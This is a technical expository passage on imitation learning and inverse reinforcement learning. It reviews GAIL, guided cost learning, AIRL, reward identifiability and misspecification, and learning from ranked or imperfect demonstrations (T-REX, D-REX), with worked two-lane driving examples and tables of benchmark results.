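| Reacher (no entropy term) | 4, 18 | 82, 98 | −61, 89 |

Ho and Ermon report that GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the five tasks other than Reacher. Its lowest average was 72 per cent, on Ant with 18 runs. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data, while cloning stayed below 60 per cent even with 240 runs. GAIL learned to run or hop from only four runs, or about 200 recorded actions.

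The linear classes gave mixed results. On Hopper, feature matching equalled the expert with four runs, and on Walker with four runs the worst-case method scored slightly higher than GAIL. On Humanoid both got just over halfway, and on Ant both did worse than acting at random. This fits Ho and Ermon's argument that a linear class works when the features suit the task and can fail badly when they don't. They write that GAIL always came out ahead on the classic tasks, but their detailed figures show feature matching slightly ahead in four of the twelve comparisons.

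Reacher is the exception. Cloning beat GAIL with 4 and with 18 expert runs, and the two were about level with 11. With four runs, GAIL without the entropy term did worse than a random policy, and adding a small entropy term raised its score from −61 to 28. Cloning probably did well because a Reacher task lasts only 50 steps, which leaves little time for small errors to build up. Theory on how many demonstrations each approach needs came later.

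Some of the scores are less reliable than the table suggests. For the classic tasks and Reacher, Ho and Ermon averaged results over seven policies trained from different random starting points. For the other five tasks, they averaged over 50 runs without repeating the training. On Walker, cloning reached 89 per cent of expert performance with 11 expert runs but only 19 per cent with 18, which suggests that chance had a large effect on individual results.

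GAIL scored above 100 in several places, although its objective doesn't reward beating the expert. On Humanoid, the learner trained on 240 expert runs averaged 10,362 points against the expert's 9,575, and its scores varied far less from run to run. It may not have copied some of the expert's occasional failures, which a perfect match would have included but short samples could easily leave out.

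GAIL needs fewer demonstrations because it practises a great deal, whereas cloning needs no practice. GAIL took 25 million simulator steps each on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to shorten training, and expected that methods with a model of the environment, or with an expert who can answer questions, would need less practice. Practice in a simulator takes only computing time, but a real car trained this way would have to make its early mistakes on the road.

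The test design also guaranteed good demonstrators. Each expert was a policy trained on the true reward, with the same controls and in the same simulator as the learner. Matching such an expert means performing well, so the scores can't show what GAIL does with a poor one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* later defined the expert in a similar way, as one or more "proficient agents". GAIL's mathematics doesn't require a proficient expert, but a user who wants good performance has to supply one.

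## Recovering the expert's reward, and what a wrong model of the expert costs

GAIL's reward fades out as training succeeds, so it can't show what the expert wanted. Many users need only a good policy, but the expert's reward matters to someone who wants to predict what the expert would do on a different road, or to train a differently built robot for the same job. Economists know this distinction from Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which argued that a rule fitted to people's past decisions stops working when their circumstances change, because they will decide differently. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) takes this critique as its motivation.

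Recovering the reward is harder than copying the behaviour. Even with a correct model of the expert, one environment is usually not enough.

### Guided cost learning

Two months before the first of the Stanford papers, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained a neural network as the reward and let a robot learn from it without a model of the dynamics. (The name uses the control engineer's word for a reward with its sign reversed.) They kept the maximum entropy model of 2008, in which a run $\tau$ with total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ has probability $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. The learner looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that maximise the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations,

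$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_\theta(\tau_i) - \ln Z, \qquad Z=\sum_\tau e^{R_\theta(\tau)}.$$

The obstacle is $Z$. A robot arm with unknown dynamics rules out the backward sweep that Ziebart and colleagues used, so the learner estimates $Z$ from $M$ runs that it has tried itself. If its controller produces run $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, the estimate is

$$Z \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

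Dividing by $q$ corrects for the controller's habits, since a run that it rarely tries has to stand for many that it missed.

The estimate of $Z$ can be badly wrong. Suppose an expert chooses between the left lane, worth 0, and the right lane, worth $d$, and goes right in two demonstrations out of three. The true log-likelihood is $\tfrac23 d - \ln(1+e^d)$, which is highest at $d=\ln 2$. Suppose also that the controller goes right one time in a hundred, and that it goes left in all ten of its trial runs. The estimate of $Z$ is then 1.01 for every value of $d$, so the estimated log-likelihood rises without limit as $d$ grows. Finn and colleagues often had this problem when they used small batches of runs, and they prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the batch.

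The ideal controller for the estimate picks runs in proportion to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$, because every run then contributes the same amount. That is also how the modelled expert behaves. The method therefore trains the reward and the controller together:

1. Run the current controller a few times and add the runs to the pool.
2. Adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable, using the pool to estimate $Z$.
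3. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, with a bonus for entropy.

A network with thousands of parameters can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. The first penalizes rewards that change at an uneven rate along a run. The second, for tasks with a goal to reach, penalizes rewards that don't rise steadily along each demonstration, which adds the assumption that the expert makes steady progress toward the goal.

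They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The tasks were setting a plate into a slot of a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another, which the robot had to find by camera. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. A cost function the researchers had written by hand for the dish task had made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates $Z$ from samples, but it never adapts the controller that produces them.

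| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring results show that the two aims differ. When the robot kept learning the reward while practising with the cup in a new position, it usually succeeded. When it took the finished reward and trained a new policy from scratch, it failed two times in three. The reward explained the demonstrations only near the runs the robot had tried. Finn and colleagues concluded that on hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

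### A discriminator with a reward inside

Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that guided cost learning was already a generative adversarial network with a particular form of discriminator. They define $D(\tau)$ as the probability that a run came from the expert, while GAIL uses the opposite convention.

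If the expert produces run $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$, the best possible discriminator is $p/(p+q)$. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio. But the learner can work out $q$, since it chose its own actions, so only $p$ is unknown. Filling in the maximum entropy model for $p$ gives

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}.$$

Let $m(\tau)$ be the average of the two terms in the denominator, and let $\mu$ be an even mixture of expert and learner runs. Apart from a constant, the usual classification loss is then

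$$\ln Z - E_p[R_\theta] - E_q[\ln q] + 2E_\mu[\ln m].$$

The proof compares the two methods piece by piece:

1. Treat $Z$ as a parameter of the discriminator. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $Z$ to zero gives $Z=E_\mu[e^{R_\theta}/m]$, which is the sampling estimate of guided cost learning with the demonstrations added to the batch.
2. With this $Z$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $-E_p[\nabla R_\theta]+E_\mu[e^{R_\theta}\,\nabla R_\theta/(Zm)]$. Guided cost learning follows the same gradient.
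3. The learner tries to raise $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $R_\theta(\tau)-\ln Z-\ln q(\tau)$. Averaged over the learner's runs, this is the expected reward plus the entropy, less a constant.

This form also fixes the fading reward. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half for every run, as in GAIL. But $R_\theta(\tau)$ is then $\ln p(\tau)$ plus a constant, and the user can extract it from the discriminator. GAIL's discriminator has no separate term for the reward, so the cost remains implicit, as Finn and colleagues note.

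The paper contains no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the run-level discriminator in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it failed on every benchmark except the simplest, swinging up a pendulum. A discriminator that classifies whole runs overfits easily and gives the policy little information about which step went wrong.

### The same driving from different rewards

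The obvious repair is to judge one state-action pair at a time:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

This version trains well, but when it succeeds, $f(s,a)$ equals $\ln\pi_E(a|s)$, the reward that fits any expert. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original task but poorly describes what the expert wants.

Suppose a soft-optimal driver on the two-lane road heads for the right lane with probability 2/3 at every step, from either lane. In the left lane, $f$ gives the action "switch" a reward of −0.41 and "stay" −1.10. In the right lane, these rewards are swapped. Now suppose the learner's car has reversed controls, so "switch" keeps it in its lane and "stay" moves it across. A learner who optimises $f$ and starts in the left lane chooses "switch" at every step, receives −0.41 each time, and never leaves that lane.

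Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a given soft-optimal policy. Pick any function $v$ of the state whatever. Then the reward

$$R(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the expert's policy, with $v$ as its value function, and no other reward with that value function does. Counting shows why so much freedom is left. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ numbers. The missing $n$ are the values of the states. An action may be attractive because it pays now or because of where it leads, and the policy shows only the total.

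For the driver, only the difference $u=v(R)-v(L)$ matters, apart from a constant added to all rewards. Each row of the following table gives a reward that produces the same driving at a discount factor of 0.5:

| $u$ | In the left lane: head left, head right | In the right lane: head left, head right | Chance of heading right if the discount factor were 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10, −0.41 | −1.10, −0.41 | 67% |
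| 1.39 | −1.10, −1.10 | 0.29, 0.29 | 78% |
| −1 | −1.10, 0.09 | −2.10, −0.91 | 57% |

The top row describes a driver who likes steering to the right and doesn't care where the car ends up. In the middle row, the driver wants to be in the right lane. In the bottom row, the driver enjoys moving to the right lane but finds it less pleasant than the left. We couldn't tell which row is correct by watching this driver on this road, however long we watched.

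### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues settle the matter by assumption. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits the discriminator's function into two networks,

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ to absorb the value of future states. Because $g$ sees only the state, it can't reward a steering movement as such.

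They prove that this works if the true reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, and every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, if training finds the best $f$, $g$ is the true reward plus a constant and $h$ is the expert's value function plus a constant. The two-lane road meets the linking condition, since a driver in the left lane can be in either lane one step later. Fitting $g$ and $h$ to the driver's probabilities gives rewards that differ by 1.39 between the lanes (the middle row of the table). In the car with reversed controls, a learner with this reward presses "stay" to reach the right lane.

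Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, which shows that the restriction to states is necessary. If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

Restricting the reward to states also makes some modeling errors detectable. An unrestricted $f$ fits the hesitant driver as well as any other, but a state-only reward implies the same odds of heading right in both lanes. This driver's odds differ, so the discriminator can still sometimes tell the learner from the expert. An analyst who sees this knows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

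The transfer experiments changed the world between learning the reward and using it. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the wall that it had learned to go round on the left now had its opening on the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then had to get along with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed world. For GAIL, which has no reusable reward, they transferred the policy itself. The scores are averages over five runs:

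| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Run-level discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, AIRL did nearly as well in the maze as training on the true reward. The ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. It scored less than half of what training on the true reward achieved, but every other method failed completely on the ant.

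When the environment stays the same, restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance. On the simulated HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward, while GAIL scored 1,643. A user therefore has to know beforehand whether the reward is for copying the expert in the same environment or for transfer to a new one. All the experts in these tests were policies trained on the true reward, so the results don't show how well AIRL would work with a worse expert.

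### Watching the expert in more than one world

The last column of the driving table suggests a different remedy that does not restrict the reward. The three drivers behave identically at a discount factor of 0.5 but differently at 0.9, because a more patient driver gives more weight to where an action leads. At 0.9 the log-odds of heading right become $\ln 2+0.4u$, so an observer who sees the same driver at both discount factors can solve for $u$.

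Cao and colleagues prove the general result that observing soft-optimal experts with the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sets of transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this requirement in terms of shaping. If a change to the reward, other than adding a constant, leaves the behaviour the same in both environments, observing the experts can't detect it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward, and extends the analysis to three experts.

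A deadline can substitute for a second environment. On the last step, the driver has no future to consider, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. The choice one step earlier then reveals the value of the lanes. On the two-lane road, two steps are enough to recover the reward, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows the value at the end of the run.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. When the policies must be estimated from data, similar environments are nearly useless. Suppose the observer knows the driver's habits perfectly at a discount factor of 0.5. Estimating $u$ with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 140 observed choices at a discount factor of 0.9, but about 180,000 at 0.51, because the effect of $u$ on the log-odds is forty times smaller there.

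The results also depend on the expert's randomness. A soft-optimal driver's odds of choosing each action show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfectly optimal driver's choices show only which is better. For optimal experts, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing the expert in suitably chosen environments can still identify a state-only reward, but only up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

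### The wrong discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the driver thinks and has to infer only the reward, but usually the analyst has to guess both. Suppose the driver who heads right with probability 2/3 has a discount factor of 0.5 and wants only to be in the right lane. The log-odds of heading right, $\ln 2$, equal the discount factor times the difference in reward between the lanes, so that difference is $2\ln 2\approx1.39$, as before. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer a difference of $\ln 2/0.9\approx0.77$ from the same recordings. Both models fit the recordings perfectly, so the recordings can't show which discount factor is right.

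If the learner's reward depends only on the lane, the mistake is harmless, since both analysts conclude that the right lane is better. But if every step in the right lane also incurs a toll of 1, in the same units, the driver would still prefer the right lane by 0.39. The mistaken analyst calculates a preference of 0.23 for the left and builds a car that never changes lanes. Misjudging the driver's reliability also rescales the estimate and can cause the same error.

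Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), asked in general which mistakes about the expert are safe. When the expert follows one rule and the analyst assumes another, they check whether the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

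The action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir does surprisingly well by the weaker standard, because it tolerates any expert whose most probable action in each state is optimal, whatever the pattern of the remaining mistakes. If our hesitant driver stays in the left lane 40 per cent of the time and occasionally leaves the right lane, the model gets the sizes of the rewards wrong, but moving over still comes out as the best action. If the driver stays in the left lane 60 per cent of the time, staying comes out as best. By the stronger standard, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong level of reliability, which just rescales the reward. As the toll example shows, even rescaling is safe only when the comparison includes nothing with a known price.

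Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics fail even the weaker test, for a very wide class of models. In the example from the earlier table, an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and allows any reward can choose $u$ freely, and every choice fits the driver's behaviour. If $u=2$, heading right gives $\ln 2-0.9\cdot2$ more immediate reward than heading left, and a learner that plans with the driver's true discount factor adds $0.5\cdot2$ for the better destination. The sum is −0.11, so this learner heads left, even though the driver prefers right and the reward fitted the driver perfectly. Skalse and Abate's 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures distances between rewards and finds that even mild errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

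### Can the learner work out the expert's irrationality too?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation isn't enough to infer a model of the expert as well as the reward, even with a preference for simple explanations. If they are right, the data alone can't prevent the serious errors that a wrong model causes.

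They describe an expert as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The decisive driver, who switches to the right lane at once and stays there, fits at least these pairs:

- a perfect planner that prefers the right lane;
- a perfectly perverse planner, which always does the worst thing for its reward, and prefers the left lane;
- a planner that ignores its reward and always drives on the right, with a reward of zero.

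Varied environments, which helped above, do not help here, because a planner that minimizes the negated reward behaves the same on every possible road as one that maximizes the original reward. A learner that settled on the negated reward and the minimizing planner would try to help the driver by staying in the left lane forever.

Simplicity doesn't reliably favour the first explanation, though most people would call it simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that produces the driver's behaviour is itself a program for that behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program. Given that program, the third pair needs only a few more symbols, for "ignore the reward", so it is within a fixed number of symbols of the simplest explanation. The second pair needs only two changes of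 sign on top of the first. They add that, for a real person, the explanation we would accept as true is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, information that the behaviour alone doesn't contain.

The proof shows that simplicity can't rule out the degenerate pairs by a wide margin. The further claim that they are simpler than the true pair rests on plausibility and is weaker. In a 2019 reply on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the reasoning proves too much, since a parallel argument would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the conditions those laws act on. I don't think the parallel removes the practical difficulty.

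Different reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, and a learner that optimises the wrong one can do exactly what the expert least wants. This makes the ambiguity more serious than in physics, where two theories that predict the same observations are interchangeable for most purposes.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from recordings of behavior. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried a mild form of this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. To choose among explanations that fit the behavior equally well, they either included some tasks whose rewards were known or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the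 wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and this reduced accuracy by more than the better model of the demonstrator improved it.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Recent work mostly accepts a fixed model of the expert and tries to learn more from each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert performs next. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a known level of randomness and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After trying each environment in turn, the learner picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for behaviour elsewhere.

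After this warm-up, the learner's worst loss across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In other environments, a further loss can remain from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

One test used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments, or in a single one of them, and then faced 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for sets whose members differed evenly and for sets in which some were near-duplicates and others isolated:

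| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In evenly varied sets of environments, most of the benefit came from having several environments, and choosing among them mattered more when the sets were uneven. With demonstrations from a single environment, the policy copied by cloning transferred better than the reward inferred by IRL, which counts against the usual argument for inferring rewards.

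In another test, with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes actively needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss as one that took them in turn and used 100. The active learner often picked mazes with no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal but has room to move wanders evenly, which shows the learner that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

The experts in these experiments fitted the model. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues consider an expert who doesn't, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. They assume that the expert still behaves soft-optimally in every environment for the same reward, which is close to the true one. The learner's guarantee then holds with an extra term, proportional to the expert's shortfall under the true reward. In their words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." More data bring the learner closer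 to the mistaken reward that the expert acted on.

A wrong guess at the expert's randomness is a case of this kind, since it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by the ratio of the actual sensitivity to the assumed one. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square of that ratio's distance from 1, so small misjudgements cause little loss. A ratio of 0.9 contributes a factor of 0.01, and a ratio of 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.25.

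The assumption of a single nearby reward excludes many ordinary mistakes. Suppose the hesitant driver dithers whenever it is time to leave the left lane, and almost never leaves the right, whichever way the controls are wired. A reward that reproduces this behavior in the normal car produces different driving in the car with reversed controls. No single reward reproduces it in both, so the guarantee does not apply to this driver.

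## Telling the learner how well the expert did

A learner can't tell from behaviour alone which demonstrations were good. Suppose half the recordings on the two-lane road come from the decisive driver and half from the hesitant one. GAIL's learner then leaves the left lane with probability 5/7 at each step, between the hesitant driver's 1/2 and the decisive driver's 1. If the right lane is worth 1 and the left lane 0, the learner's return is 5/6, halfway between the decisive driver's 1 and the hesitant driver's 2/3. More recordings in the same proportions would only make the learner copy the mixture more exactly.

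Syed and Schapire's method avoids this problem by assuming the designer knows which features are good. Later methods rely on people to judge the demonstrations, or on an assumption that replaces their judgement.

### Scores for single actions

A basketball fan can recognise a good pass without being able to make one. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use this example to argue that scoring behaviour is often cheaper than demonstrating it well. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones:

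$$p(s,a) = \alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(s,a).$$

A labeller gives a pair a confidence score $r(s,a)$, the probability that it came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, $p_{\text{opt}} = r\,p/\alpha$. The learner can therefore turn the mixed data into optimal data by giving each pair a weight of $r/\alpha$ in GAIL's objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\; E_\pi[\ln D(s,a)] + E_p\Big[\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\ln\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

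In the mixed driving data, only the hesitant driver stays in the left lane, so the correct score for that action is 0. The correct score for the other two recorded pairs is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0 and 1.2, and the reweighted data match the decisive driver's exactly. If a labeller instead gives staying in the left lane a score of 0.3, the learner stays there one time in six. If every pair gets the same score, the method reduces to GAIL.

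With scores for single actions, the learner can do better than even its only demonstrator. If all the data come from the hesitant driver, the learner can drop the lingering and still end up driving like the decisive driver. But it can't find a good action that nobody demonstrated.

Scoring every pair would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues developed two methods that need scores for only some of them. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then uses the weighted objective. The second, IC-GAIL, avoids the errors of this extra step. It blends the learner's behaviour with the bad part of the data, in the same proportions as in the recordings, and trains the learner until the blend matches the whole data set:

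$$\min_\pi\max_D\; E_p[\ln(1-D)] + \alpha\,E_\pi[\ln D] + E_p[(1-r)\ln D].$$

The bad parts are the same on both sides, so the learner's part has to match the optimal policy. If $\alpha$, the learner's share of the blend, is small, the learner hardly affects the blend and gets little guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to 0.7 in their tests, although only about a third of the data was optimal.

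The tests used simulated robots, with data drawn equally from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones. A fifth of the pairs had scores. Both methods did far better than GAIL trained on the same pairs without scores, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but performed better by the end of training. The improvement was smallest on the Walker2d task, which Wu and colleagues attribute to too little scored data. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on the one task where they tried it. The scores came from a trained classifier instead of human labellers, so the tests don't show how accurately people would score single movements of a robot's joints.

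*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the scores along with the policy, using a second loss that measures how good the resulting policy is. The method therefore depends on that loss instead of on a labeller. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises most such work for applying quality too coarsely, for example with one weight per recording, and adds continuous quality signals to a policy with several levels.

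### Rankings of whole runs

People often find it easier to say which of two runs was better than to score each action. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give higher-ranked runs a larger total reward. Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the network's total over the states of run $\tau$, and let $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ mean that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. The network minimises

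$$-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\ln\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is the same exponential formula as for the soft-optimal expert, but here it describes the person comparing the runs. T-REX has no model of how the demonstrator acts. It needs the ranking to be roughly correct, but the demonstrations can all be poor.

A single ranking is enough to show which lane is preferred on the two-lane road. Suppose the decisive driver's run visits the lanes L, R, R, R and the hesitant driver's visits L, L, R, R. If a judge prefers the first run, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the right lane's reward minus the left's. The loss falls as $d$ rises, so training raises the right lane's reward relative to the left's. Earlier methods had no ranking, so they could infer this preference from the hesitant driver only by assuming a pattern of mistakes.

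The ranking doesn't determine how large the preference is, because the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows. On this road, the learner only needs to know which lane is preferred, but if the right lane had a toll, it would also need to know by how much.

The better driver in the pair needn't be good. Suppose the judge ranks the hesitant driver above one who leaves the left lane with probability 1/4. The hesitant driver spends more time in the right lane, so the inferred reward again favours that lane. A learner that optimises this reward switches at once and earns 1, while the hesitant driver earns 2/3 and the other earns 2/5.

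T-REX compares short excerpts to get thousands of training examples from a few runs. Some of the labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good stretch. Once the reward is ready, the learner solves one ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from a program at different stages of its training. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but hid the score from the reward network. T-REX received only the screen images, while GAIL also received the demonstrator's actions. GAIL learned only from the policy that produced the best demonstration, because poor data made it perform much worse.

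| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 356 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 0.3 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 0.3 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 0 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 370 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game but Hero. Its scores are averages for the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The Q\*bert result is also weaker evidence than the score suggests, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly and the learner scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

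On simulated robots, whether the learner outperformed the best demonstration depended on the task. With the worst set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, the learner travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration and 199 for a policy trained on the true reward. On Ant, with the better of two sets, the learner travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

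On Hopper, another robot task, T-REX tolerated ranking errors in about 15 per cent of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations and took the most common of six answers for each pair. Between 59 and 88 per cent of the resulting labels were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The share of correct labels doesn't by itself predict success. With 59 per cent correct on Enduro, T-REX's score fell to 0.03, from 587 with the true ranking, but with 63 per cent correct on Beam Rider, it did slightly better than with the true ranking.

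T-REX was trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by score, and beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game in which the best novice scored 2,600 points.

Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, and in some cases even these may be unnecessary. Brown and colleagues ranked a learning robot's attempts by date, assuming it had improved with practice. The results were comparable to those with the true ranking in most tests.

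Recent methods differ in the judgements they use and in how the learner uses them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and report that their method matches or outperforms earlier ones based on ratings or comparisons. *TROFI* (2025) ranks only some of the runs in a fixed data set and uses those ranked runs to infer a reward for offline learning.

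### Rankings from added noise

A few months after T-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the human judge. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$.
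3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, and optimise it.

The new assumption is that noise lowers performance, which in turn requires a demonstrator who is better than random.

The hesitant driver satisfies this assumption. In the left lane, noise changes nothing, because this driver already chooses at random there. In the right lane, noise makes the clone leave some of the time. Its discounted visits to the left lane are

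$$x(L) = \frac{4+2\epsilon}{3+\epsilon},$$

which rises from 4/3 without noise to 3/2 for purely random driving. The cleaner runs contain more of the right lane, so D-REX infers that the right lane is better and the learner then drives decisively. It has learned this from the hesitant driver alone, with an assumption about noise in place of the judge.

D-REX fails for the driver who leaves the left lane with probability 1/4. This driver earns 0.4 and a random driver earns 0.5, so adding noise moves the clone towards the right lane. D-REX ranks the noisier runs lower and therefore assigns the left lane a higher reward, so the learner stays in the left lane forever.

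Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Let $\eta$ be the largest error of the learned reward in any state, $\pi^*$ the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features plus this error, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1, success is certain when

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_E) \;>\; \max_i\big|\mu_i(\pi^*)-\mu_i(\hat\pi)\big| + \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

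A worse demonstrator leaves more room for error. The hesitant driver falls 1/3 short of the optimum, so a learner with optimal feature totals is guaranteed to outperform the driver if $\eta$ is below 1/12. This condition is stricter than necessary, since any reward that favours the right lane gives perfect driving on this road. It is also hard to use, because checking it requires the true reward.

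Another of their results explains why rankings can help even with an optimal expert. The driver who always chose the right lane on the three-lane road left no evidence about which of the other two was better. Ranking a run in the middle lane above one in the left lane provides it. With linear rewards, each ranked pair rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane. The proof shows that each comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards if the pairs are chosen at random and ranked correctly, so seven comparisons remove about 99 per cent.

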